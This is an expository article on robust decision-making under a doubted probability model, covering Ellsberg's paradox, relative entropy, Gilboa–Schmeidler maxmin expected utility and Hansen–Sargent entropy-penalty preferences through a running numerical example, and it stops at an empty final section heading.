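# Robust decisions under a doubted probability model: entropy penalties and maxmin expected utility

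## Acting on a probability model one does not fully trust

Decision theory under model uncertainty studies how to choose when one has probabilities for what may happen but doubts them. The usual advice, to pick the plan with the highest expected utility, takes the probabilities as given. But an engineer who estimated a failure rate from twenty trial runs, or a central bank that works from a small model of the economy, has good reason to think the probabilities are off by some unknown amount. Economists have developed two main ways to account for that doubt. Maxmin expected utility, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, judges a plan by its lowest expected utility across a fixed set of distributions. The robust control of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent considers every distribution, adds to the plan's expected utility under each one a penalty that grows with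 its distance from the original model, and judges the plan by the lowest total.

### Expected utility under a baseline

A decision problem starts from a set of states, the ways the world might turn out, each described fully enough to settle what every plan would yield. An act, or plan, is a choice that yields a definite utility in each state, where utility is a number for how good the result is by the agent's own lights. The baseline model, written q, is the one probability distribution over the states under which the agent evaluated its plans. If f(s) is the utility of plan f in state s, the expected utility of f under the baseline is the probability-weighted sum

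E_q[f] = Σ q(s) f(s), taken over all states s.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles with known probabilities satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped the requirement that the probabilities be known. A person whose choices satisfy his seven postulates behaves as though she held a single probability distribution over the states of the world and maximised expected utility under it. An observer infers these personal probabilities from her choices, and Savage's theory does not require them to match actual frequencies.

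Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan A depends on a process and yields a utility of 100 if the process works and 0 if it fails. Plan B yields 80 for certain. These utilities already reflect any ordinary risk aversion. The baseline model puts the probability of failure at 0.1, so A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the agent picks A. Plan A has the higher expected utility as long as the failure probability is below 0.2. At 0.3, its expected utility is only 70.

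The result is 90 whether the 0.1 is estimated from ten thousand recorded runs or simply guessed. Choosing A in the first case and B in the second seems reasonable, but the formula does not account for how the probability was obtained.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

Economists usually trace the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. An insurer mostly faces risk, while an entrepreneur judging a new market faces uncertainty. For a person facing one isolated decision, Knight wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between the two. Savage's theorem made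 the distinction even less important, since a person who obeys its postulates assigns a probability to every event.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which the difference seems to matter, even for a single draw. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Most people choose Urn II for a bet on red, and most also choose it for a bet on black.

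No single probability fits both answers. Let r be the person's probability of drawing red from Urn I, and suppose she prefers $100 to nothing. If she prefers Urn II for the bet on red, then r must be below 0.5. If she prefers Urn II for the bet on black, then 1 − r must be below 0.5, so r must be above 0.5. Her attitude to risk cannot explain these choices, because each bet has the same two prizes and the argument holds for any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing. Assigning probabilities to the 101 possible mixtures in Urn I does not remove the contradiction either, because any such probabilities average out to a single chance of red.

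A set of probabilities does fit her choices. Suppose she thinks the chance of red in Urn I could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and she judges each bet by its worst case. Each colour then has a worst-case chance of 0.4 in Urn I, compared with 0.5 in Urn II. Ellsberg used the term ambiguity for situations like this, where a person has some information but little confidence in any one reasonable distribution over the others.

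Ellsberg's own report was weak evidence about behaviour because he only put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, among them several leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Savage also broke them when Ellsberg tested him, sadly but without changing his mind. Laboratory experiments over the next two decades found the same pattern often enough to establish that it is systematic. A minority prefers the unknown urn both times, which also contradicts any single probability, and Ellsberg regarded that choice as no less reasonable.

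Ellsberg cared about whether people *ought* to choose this way, which is a separate question from whether they do. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, replied in the same journal issue that mixing the bets with a coin toss shows that this pattern of choice is a mistake. With the two urns, someone who lets a fair coin pick the colour wins from Urn I with probability one half, whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn used this way is as good as the known one. This is an objection to anyone who refuses Urn I under all circumstances. It is less clear that it applies to someone who must bet on a named colour, and Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the choice. In the example of the two plans, the agent cannot toss a coin to decide whether it profits from the process working or from its failing.

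### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The person facing the urn can write down all 101 possible mixtures, and one of them is correct. A list of models of an economy, a climate or a machine rarely includes a correct one. *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017) therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes within a model, where their probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where the agent does not know how much weight each deserves. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, which are approximations with unknown flaws.

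In the running example, an agent who is sure that the failure probability is 0.1 faces only risk. If one engineer's model puts it at 0.1 and another's at 0.3, and the agent cannot tell which engineer is right, the agent faces ambiguity. If both engineers assumed that the parts fail independently, but in fact several fail together on a hot day, both models are misspecified. For a single run of the process, the error still amounts to a different failure probability, perhaps 0.35, but nobody has a model that produces that number.

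A Bayesian handles ambiguity by putting prior probabilities on the candidate models and averaging over them, though not all of Ellsberg's subjects would accept this approach. Averaging does not address misspecification, because a prior over the two engineers' models gives no weight to a third that neither of them thought of. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) note in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* that statisticians and control theorists have long worried about misspecification, while formal decision theory has mostly left it out. They quote the statistician George Box, who held that since every model is wrong, a scientist should watch for the errors that matter and not worry about "mice when there are tigers abroad."

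Box's remark also suggests why the doubt needs some limit. If the agent takes every distribution equally seriously, including one under which plan A is certain to fail, then plan A is worth 0, and the agent rejects every plan that could conceivably fail in favour of one that cannot. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, there may be little useful to say about the decision. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, note that attending only to best guesses ignores bad possibilities worth considering, while attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times. Avoiding both problems requires a way to measure how far a feared distribution lies from the baseline.

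### Relative entropy

The measure that most of this literature uses is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an alternative distribution p and a baseline q it is

R(p||q) = Σ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) ), taken over all states s.

The likelihood ratio p(s)/q(s) measures how much more probable state s is under p than under q. Relative entropy is the average, under p, of the logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

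Suppose the baseline is a fair coin and the alternative lands heads with probability 0.6. Then

R = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats.

Moving the coin twice as far, to 0.7, gives a relative entropy of about 0.082 nats, roughly four times as much. The growth is approximately quadratic for the coin and exactly quadratic for a normal baseline whose mean the alternative shifts by w standard deviations. The relative entropy is then w²/2, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations also gives 0.020 nats.

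Relative entropy generally changes with the order in which two distributions are compared, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The process on which plan A depends shows this better than the coin does, because its baseline probabilities are unequal.

| Failure probability p | Expected utility of plan A | Nats to move from 0.1 to p | Nats to move from p to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
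| 0.2 | 80 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.303 | infinite |

The infinite entry occurs because the process is certain to fail under the baseline. The state in which it works therefore has probability zero, and the likelihood ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. In general, R(p||q), written throughout with the feared alternative p first and the baseline q second, is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q. An agent who measures doubt this way can worry that the baseline's probabilities are wrong, even very wrong, but cannot consider an event with zero baseline probability at any finite penalty.

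The reason usually given for using relative entropy, R(p||q), rather than the plain difference between the probabilities is statistical. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951 for the problem of discriminating between populations, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* records. It is the average amount of evidence against q that each observation provides when p is true. If the process really fails one time in five, each run adds an average of 0.044 nats of evidence against the baseline of 0.1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a log-likelihood ratio of about 3.0, takes about 67 runs, so the engineer with twenty trials could easily be working from a baseline that makes plan A look ten percentage points better than it is.

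Stein's lemma, set out in TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis*, makes the link exact for long samples. If the chance that a test wrongly rejects p is capped at a fixed level, the smallest achievable chance of accepting p when q is true shrinks roughly as exp(−n R(p||q)), where n is the number of observations. The lemma gives only the exponential rate, and at modest sample sizes the actual error can be a good deal larger than this expression suggests. In the coin example, a test that wrongly rejects the biased coin at most 5% of the time still mistakes a fair coin for the biased one in about 38% of cases after 100 tosses, and in about one case in a million after 1,000.

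### Two lines of work that met around 2000

The practice of judging a choice by its worst case predates both entropy penalties and maxmin expected utility. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald recast statistics as a theory of decisions. He considered a statistician who does not know some parameter and declines to put probabilities on it. His minimax rule picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed that the decision maker might know a set containing the true distribution, and look at the best and worst expected payoffs over that set.

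Ellsberg built on this in 1961 with his own rule, which takes a weighted average of a plan's expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the set. The weight on the best estimate represents the agent's confidence in it. If plan A's estimated failure probability is 0.1, the set runs up to 0.3, and the agent gives the estimate a weight of one half, then A scores ½ × 90 + ½ × 70 = 80, level with plan B. Ellsberg gave no axioms for the rule. Axioms for choice with a set of distributions did not appear until Gilboa and Schmeidler published theirs in 1989.

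Control theorists design rules for steering a system that changes over time. According to Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, they assumed until about 1975 that their model of the system was correct. When they found that policies designed on this assumption sometimes performed much worse than they should have, they began to look for policies that would work acceptably across a set of models close to their approximating model. They used a worst-case calculation to find them.

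Macroeconomists were meanwhile adopting the older version, which they needed for rational expectations models. The people in these models know the probabilities that the model implies, so they have no reason to doubt it. Hansen and Sargent thought this odd, given how freely economists doubt their own models, and proposed giving the people in the model the same doubts. They tried the engineers' newer methods on a small model of monetary policy. The robust interest-rate rules did worse than the standard optimal rule when the model was exactly right, and better under the distortions they were designed to withstand.

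The two lines of work fit together. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory treats the set of distributions as part of the decision maker's preferences and gives no method for choosing it, much as Savage's theory gives no method for choosing a prior. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, supplied a method. They start from one approximating model and include every distribution whose relative entropy from it stays below some limit. These distributions are hard to tell from the approximating model with finite data, and together they can serve as Gilboa and Schmeidler's set.

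## Maxmin expected utility: judging a plan by the worst distribution in a set

Suppose the engineer who put the failure probability at 0.1 will only vouch for a range, from 0.05 to 0.25. Plan A is then worth somewhere between 75 and 95, depending on which probability in the range is right, while plan B is worth 80 whatever the probability. An agent who follows the maxmin criterion compares the two lowest figures, 75 for A and 80 for B, and picks B. For any set C of distributions, the criterion gives a plan f the value

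V(f) = min E_p[f], taken over all p in C,

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest value. Wald and Hurwicz had proposed rules of this kind decades earlier. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, found the conditions on a person's preferences under which she chooses exactly as the formula prescribes.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, in which a plan may yield a lottery with known odds in each state. This lets us mix plans. In each state, the mixture αf + (1−α)g yields the result of f with chance α and the result of g with chance 1−α, so its utility in state s is αf(s) + (1−α)g(s). A sure outcome, written k, is a plan that yields the same thing in every state. In the table, f ≿ g means that f is at least as good as g, ≻ means strictly better, and ∼ means equally good.

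| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The agent can rank any two plans, and the ranking is transitive |
| Certainty independence | For 0 < α < 1: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1−α)k ≻ αg + (1−α)k | Mixing two plans with the same sure outcome never reverses their ranking |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | No plan is infinitely better or worse than another |
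| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | A plan that does at least as well in every state is at least as good |
| Uncertainty aversion | For 0 < α < 1: if f ∼ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≿ f | Mixing two equally good plans never makes things worse |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent between all plans |

Four of these are standard in expected utility theory. The two about mixtures, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, replace the ordinary independence axiom, in which k can be any plan. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that ordinary independence does not allow for hedging.

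Suppose an insurance contract pays 100 if the process fails and nothing if it works. Its worst case is a failure probability of 0.05, where it is worth 5. A half-and-half mixture of plan A with this contract yields 50 whether or not the process fails, so its value doesn't depend on the failure probability. The same mixture with plan B yields 40 if the process works and 90 if it fails, which is worth 42.5 at worst. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B, even though it prefers plan B to plan A. This reversal violates the ordinary independence axiom. An agent with a single failure probability would not make it, because both comparisons favour A exactly when that probability is below 0.2.

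Certainty independence permits it because the contract is not a sure outcome. A sure outcome cannot hedge either plan, so mixing both plans with one does not change their ranking. Mixed half-and-half with a sure 20, plan A is worth 47.5 and plan B is worth 50, so B stays ahead. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, compare such a mixture to a change in the unit of measurement. The axiom still rules out some behaviour that looks reasonable. Mixing with a sure outcome of zero shrinks the stakes, so someone who turns down A at full size but would accept it at a tenth of the size violates the axiom. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the choice, because the stakes are already measured in utility.

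The uncertainty aversion axiom rules out a preference for unknown odds. Some of Ellsberg's subjects showed this preference by choosing the undisclosed urn for a bet on either colour. If such a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, she prefers each bet to a half-and-half mixture of the two, which is Raiffa's coin toss, and the axiom forbids this. A maxmin agent accepts Raiffa's point about the toss but still values a bet on one named colour less than the toss.

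Ellsberg's second example, which has three colours, shows the effect of hedging more clearly. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet yields 10 units of utility. The agent's set contains every distribution that gives black a probability of one third.

| Bet | Pays if black | Pays if red | Pays if yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
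| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

The agent prefers black to red, but prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, the pattern Ellsberg described. No single distribution gives both rankings, since the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite. Adding a prize for yellow helps the bet on red by removing its dependence on the unknown proportion, but it doesn't help the bet on black in this way.

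### How the axioms produce a set

Anyone who uses the maxmin formula satisfies the first five axioms in the table other than non-degeneracy. Conversely, anyone who satisfies those five chooses as if she maximised her lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every average of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. If non-degeneracy also holds, the set is unique.

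The harder half of the proof is to construct the set from the preferences. Among sure outcomes, certainty independence amounts to ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function. Every plan f also has a sure equivalent, an outcome the agent finds exactly as good. Call its utility I(f). Certainty independence then gives

I(λf + k) = λI(f) + k for every positive λ and every constant k,

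and uncertainty aversion gives

I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g).

In the running example, plan A and the insurance contract are worth 75 and 5 separately, but 100 together.

It follows that the plans worth at least a given amount form a convex region. For any plan f, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat surface that touches such a region at f without cutting through it. Monotonicity makes the surface's coefficients non-negative, so once scaled to sum to one they form a probability distribution. Under that distribution, the expected utility of f equals I(f), and the expected utility of every other plan g is at least I(g). Gilboa and Schmeidler collect the distributions for all plans and add their averages and limits. Every distribution in the resulting set gives f an expected utility of at least I(f), and at least one gives exactly I(f), so I(f) is the minimum.

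The set's uniqueness follows from the same theorem. If two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a distribution that the other lacked. A flat surface would separate this distribution from the other set, and its coefficients would describe a plan whose lowest expected utility differed between the two sets. That plan would then have two different sure equivalents, which is impossible. Uniqueness requires convexity because the endpoints 0.05 and 0.25 alone give the same minima as the whole range between them, and so lead to the same choices.

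The set contains only one distribution exactly when hedging never benefits the agent, meaning that f ∼ g always implies ½f + ½g ∼ g. Otherwise it can have almost any shape. Gilboa and Marinacci note that Schmeidler's earlier theory, based on probabilities that need not be additive, could not represent some sets, such as the set of all distributions within a given distance of a best guess. The maxmin theorem covers those sets too.

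### Hypotheses about the world, or a summary of choices

Wald treated the set as a list of hypotheses about how the data arise. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in the working paper that preceded their article, cite his view that minimax is "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when a prior does not exist or is unknown. They note that their axioms imply his criterion, since minimising the largest expected loss is the same as maximising the lowest expected utility. On Wald's reading, the range from 0.05 to 0.25 is a claim about the process, and another engineer could dispute it with data.

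On the subjective reading, an observer infers the set from the agent's choices, as with Savage's probabilities. If she values plan A at a sure 75 and the insurance contract at a sure 5, the observer can solve for both ends of her range, though she may never have thought about either number. Solving 100(1 − p) = 75 gives p = 0.25, and solving 100p = 5 gives p = 0.05. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, warn that a set found this way need not match any set of probabilities given to the agent from outside. An engineer whose data leave open everything from 0.02 to 0.40 might still act on the narrower range because she is only moderately cautious. Her choices then reflect both her information and her attitude, which an observer cannot easily separate.

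### Completing a ranking that requires unanimity

In their 2010 paper, Gilboa and colleagues also explain how someone who starts with a set of hypotheses might arrive at maxmin. They describe the agent by two rankings. The first contains only the preferences she could convince other people are right, which they call objectively rational. The second covers every choice she has to make, and they call these choices subjectively rational, meaning only that nobody can convince her they are wrong.

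The objective ranking follows a unanimity rule that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986. Plan f ranks at least as high as g only if E_p[f] ≥ E_p[g] for every p in C. This leaves A and B unranked, since the range includes failure probabilities on both sides of 0.2. The unanimity rule satisfies ordinary independence, because mixing f and g with the same third plan in the same proportion preserves the inequality under every p. But the agent still has to choose a plan when f is better under some distributions and g is better under others.

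Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires her to accept in her own choices whatever she can prove to others. Caution requires her to rank a sure outcome at least as high as an uncertain plan unless she can prove that the plan is at least as good. In the running example, A is worth 75 or more at every probability in the range, so by Consistency she ranks it at least as high as a sure 75. She cannot prove that A is as good as a sure 76, because it is worth less than that at 0.25, so by Caution she ranks the sure 76 at least as high as A. The same argument works for any sure amount above 75, so A is worth exactly 75 to her, its minimum. Uncertainty aversion, which was an axiom in 1989, now follows from Caution.

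The argument depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as much more demanding than Consistency. If the agent drops Caution and keeps the other axioms for maxmin, she may use any smaller closed convex set inside C. If she also adopts ordinary independence, she must use a single distribution from C. The argument therefore supports maxmin for someone who already thinks that sure outcomes should be chosen by default, but it gives little reason to adopt maxmin to someone who would rather settle the disagreement about A and B another way, such as by using the baseline.

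### Only the worst member counts

A maxmin agent judges a plan only by its lowest expected utility. If plan B paid 76 instead of 80, she would still choose it, although A is better at every failure probability from 0.05 up to 0.24, which is 95% of the range. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the rule is extreme if C contains every distribution that the hard evidence doesn't rule out. But they answer that the agent can use a smaller set, and that what counts as hard evidence is partly her own judgement, much like a statistician's choice of significance level.

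The objection is weaker on the subjective reading, because someone who would take A over a sure 76 does not have 0.25 in her set. I think this defence works for describing choices, but it does not help someone who wants advice, because she needs the set before she can choose.

A less pessimistic variant, α-maxmin, also gives weight to the best distribution in the set. It scores a plan by

α min E_p[f] + (1 − α) max E_p[f], both taken over all p in C.

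Ellsberg's own rule weighed the worst case against the best estimate rather than the best case. Under α-maxmin, plan A scores 95 − 20α, so the agent picks A if α is below 0.75. Ordinary maxmin corresponds to α = 1. When α is below one half, the agent prefers to bet on Ellsberg's undisclosed urn whichever colour wins, which violates uncertainty aversion. When α is between one half and one and there are only two states, the agent behaves like an ordinary maxmin agent with a narrower range. For example, an agent with α = 0.75 and a range from 0.05 to 0.25 makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with a range from 0.10 to 0.20.

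### Where the set comes from

The axioms don't determine which set to use, just as Savage's don't determine which prior to use. Gilboa and Marinacci use this gap in Savage's theory to argue for sets. They describe a couple, John and Lisa, who are both 70, smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. The two look up their risk of heart disease over the next ten years on five medical websites. John's results are 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%, and Lisa's range from 11% to 27%. Gilboa and Marinacci question how rational it would be for John to pick one of his figures and base an important decision on it.

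Maxmin makes a different part of the problem arbitrary, because the result depends heavily on which estimates John collects, and especially on whether he includes an outlier. If he goes without extra insurance, his worst case is a 53% risk, which comes from one website. If he finds a sixth site that puts his risk at 70%, his worst case jumps to 70%, while the average of the estimates only rises from 36% to about 42%. A hundred more sites that agree on 25% would not change his worst case. An agent can build the set more systematically by including every distribution whose relative entropy from a baseline is within some bound, but must still choose the bound.

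### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, reject the idea that Ellsberg's choices are rational, so their criticism applies to maxmin and every other theory that treats those choices as a rational response to ambiguity. They ask whether a person would feel embarrassed by her choices once someone had explained the consequences, and they look for such consequences in decisions with more than one step. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, works through several numerical examples.

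One of them uses the three-colour urn. The agent can bet on red-or-yellow or black-or-yellow immediately, or she can first learn for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins 10, and if it is not, she bets on red or black. Before she learns anything, she prefers red-or-yellow, which is worth 6.67 at worst, to black-or-yellow, which is worth 3.33 at worst. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, she updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black is then between one third and one, and the probability of red is between zero and two thirds. A bet on black is now worth 3.33 at worst and a bet on red is worth nothing at worst, so she bets on black and abandons her original plan to bet on red.

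If she foresees this, she refuses the information and would even pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed. If she does not foresee it, she may pay a small fee to take the route with information and end up with the black-or-yellow bet, which she could have had without the fee.

She could also force herself to keep to her plan, but then sunk costs affect her choices. Suppose she starts with no prize on yellow and can buy one of 10 for 3. The purchase raises her worst case from 3.33 to 3.67, so she buys it and plans to bet on red if the ball is not yellow. At a price of 4 she would not buy it, and would bet on black. Once she knows the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in the money she has already spent.

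Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this agent is not averse to information as such. Refusing it also ensures that she bets according to her present preferences rather than her later ones. If she could commit to betting on red, she would not mind learning about the colour. Siniscalchi then alters the example so that without information she can bet only on black-or-yellow or on red alone, while with information she can also achieve red-or-yellow. In this version, an agent who can commit strictly prefers to learn, while one who cannot is indifferent because she ends up with the equivalent of black-or-yellow either way.

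Al-Najjar and Weinstein had considered the appeal to commitment and found it weak. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes has an urge she cannot reason away, but an agent devised her own method for handling uncertainty and can replace it. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences the agent has after every chance to reconsider. If she still holds them, calling them irrational only expresses the critic's taste. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings about an agent who forces herself to keep to her plan, but is not persuaded by the sunk-cost example. Siniscalchi instead offers a case, meant as a stronger objection, in which such an agent treats the same information as ambiguous in one problem and not in another.

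Siniscalchi shows in his reply that the agent's behaviour is coherent, but an agent who cannot commit herself still gives up information that she could have used. This loss matters little for a single choice between A and B, where she learns nothing between choosing and seeing the result. It matters more for a sequence of choices, and theorists often restrict the set of distributions in such problems so that her later choices agree with her plan.

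The two sides also disagree about why people make Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are rightly wary of bets whose odds someone else may have rigged, and carry this habit into laboratories where nobody has rigged anything. Siniscalchi doubts that most subjects, across several countries and age groups, are making that mistake, and points to experiments that tried to control for it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories do not make Ellsberg's choices rational, but thinks ambiguity should still affect decisions. For Nehring, a rational agent seeks choices that are robust to ambiguity and does not try to avoid ambiguity itself. Such choices depend on the context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Nehring calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response that appears when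 one imposes those conditions anyway.

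## The entropy penalty: making distant distributions costly

A maxmin agent whose range for the failure probability runs from 0.05 to 0.25 takes 0.25 fully into account and ignores 0.26. Few engineers could defend so sharp an edge. In 2001, Hansen and Sargent, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, introduced a criterion that has no edge. Their agent considers every distribution, but a distribution counts for less the further it lies from the baseline. The multiplier criterion gives a plan f the value

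V(f) = min { E_p[f] + θ R(p||q) }, over all distributions p.

The positive parameter θ is the penalty, in units of utility, for each nat of relative entropy. The agent looks for the lowest total of expected utility and penalty, so penalising a distribution makes it a weaker candidate for the worst case. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the minimisation as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks p to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for moving away from q. A high θ penalises such moves heavily, which suits an agent who trusts the baseline, while a low θ suits one who doubts it strongly.

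With plan A and θ = 100, the total is 90 if the opponent leaves the failure probability at 0.1. Moving it to 0.2 lowers expected utility to 80 and adds a penalty of 4.4 (θ times 0.044 nats), for a total of 84.4. At 0.3 the total is 70 + 15.4 = 85.4, and at 0.5 it is 50 + 51.1 = 101.1, which is worse for the opponent than leaving the probability at 0.1. The minimum lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

### The closed form

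A short calculation finds the minimum for any plan. Weight each state's baseline probability by exp(−f(s)/θ), and divide by the total Z = E_q[exp(−f/θ)] so that the results sum to one:

p*(s) = q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

f(s) = −θ ln Z − θ ln( p*(s)/q(s) ).

Now put this expression for f(s) into the criterion. The terms in q cancel, and for any distribution p

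E_p[f] + θ R(p||q) = −θ ln Z + θ R(p||p*).

Only the last term depends on p. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions agree, so the total is lowest at p = p*. The worst-case distribution is therefore p*, and the value of the plan is

V(f) = −θ ln E_q[exp(−f/θ)].

For plan A at θ = 100, Z is 0.9 × exp(−1) + 0.1 ≈ 0.431. Its value is −100 × ln 0.431 ≈ 84.1, and the worst-case failure probability is 0.1/0.431 ≈ 0.23. Plan B yields 80 in both states, so the opponent can't lower its value by changing the probabilities. The agent picks A because 84.1 is greater than 80.

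Statisticians call the step from q to p* exponential tilting. It multiplies the odds of the worse of two states against the better by e for every θ units of utility that separate them. Under the baseline, the odds of failure are 1 to 9. The two outcomes of plan A are 100 apart, so at θ = 100 the odds become e to 9, and at θ = 50 they become e² to 9, a failure probability of 0.45. Bad states gain probability because moving probability to them lowers expected utility the most per nat of relative entropy. The opponent stops when no further shift would lower expected utility by more than it raises the penalty. The sum f(s) + θ ln(p*(s)/q(s)) then has the same value in every state. For plan A at θ = 100, the sum is 100 − 15.9 if the process works and 0 + 84.1 if it fails, and both equal V(A).

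| θ | Worst-case failure probability | Expected utility of A under it | Penalty | Value of A | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.10 | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 | A |
| 200 | 0.15 | 84.5 | 2.9 | 87.4 | A |
| 100 | 0.23 | 76.8 | 7.3 | 84.1 | A |
| 66 | 0.34 | 66.4 | 13.5 | 79.9 | B, narrowly |
| 50 | 0.45 | 54.9 | 20.4 | 75.3 | B |
| 20 | 0.94 | 5.7 | 39.2 | 44.9 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at a θ of about 66. As θ rises towards infinity, the penalty becomes too large for any move away from the baseline, and the criterion turns into expected utility. As θ falls towards zero, the penalty becomes negligible, and the value of a plan falls to its utility in the worst state that has positive baseline probability, which is 0 for plan A.

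At θ = 100 the agent chooses A even though B would be better if the probability of failure really were 0.23. The criterion uses 0.23 because that value minimizes expected utility plus the entropy penalty, not because she believes it. The penalty there is 7.3, which reflects how implausible she finds a shift of that size. The worst-case distribution also changes with the plan. The insurance contract that pays 100 if the process fails has its bad outcome when the process works, so the same agent at the same θ evaluates it with a failure probability of 0.04. She values the contract at 6.5 and plan A at 84.1, a total of 90.6, but holding both yields a sure 100, so she gains from hedging, as a maxmin agent does.

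### Rare disasters weigh more than spread

For a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to

V = μ − σ²/(2θ).

The tilt lowers the mean by σ²/θ and leaves the variance unchanged. The penalty adds back half of that reduction. More generally, when θ is large, the value of any plan is close to its baseline expected utility minus the variance of its utility divided by 2θ. *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an open lecture from the quantitative economics project QuantEcon, gives the full expansion, which involves every cumulant of the utility. The cumulants are a series of numbers that begins with the mean, the variance and a measure of skewness.

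Skewness matters a good deal in the running example. Plan A has a variance of 900, so at θ = 100 the approximation gives 90 − 4.5 = 85.5, more than the true 84.1. Most of the gap comes from A's small chance of a large loss. Plan C, which yields 80 with probability 0.9 and 180 with probability 0.1, has the same baseline mean and variance as A, so an agent who penalised variance alone would rank the two equally at every θ. But C's rare outcome is a good one, and under the entropy penalty C is worth 86.5 at θ = 100. At θ = 50, C is worth 84.5 and A only 75.3, so the agent would prefer C to a sure 80, but a sure 80 to A.

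### A floor under expected utility

Because V is the minimum over all p, moving the penalty to the other side gives an inequality that holds for every distribution:

E_p[f] ≥ V(f) − θ R(p||q).

Hansen and Sargent call this a robustness bound. It limits how quickly a plan's expected utility can fall as the truth moves away from the agent's model, whatever form the error takes. For plan A at θ = 100, the floor is 84.1 minus 100 for each nat of distance from her model. If the true failure probability is 0.3, which is 0.154 nats away, the floor is 68.7 and the actual expected utility is 70. If it is 0.5, the floor is 33.0 and the actual expected utility is 50.

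With θ = 50 the floor starts lower, at 75.3, and falls half as fast. At 0.3 it is 67.6, slightly less informative than before, but at 0.5 it is 49.8, almost exactly right. A lower θ therefore weakens the guarantee against small errors and strengthens it against large ones. This interpretation makes V useful even to someone who doesn't believe there is an opponent.

### The breakdown point

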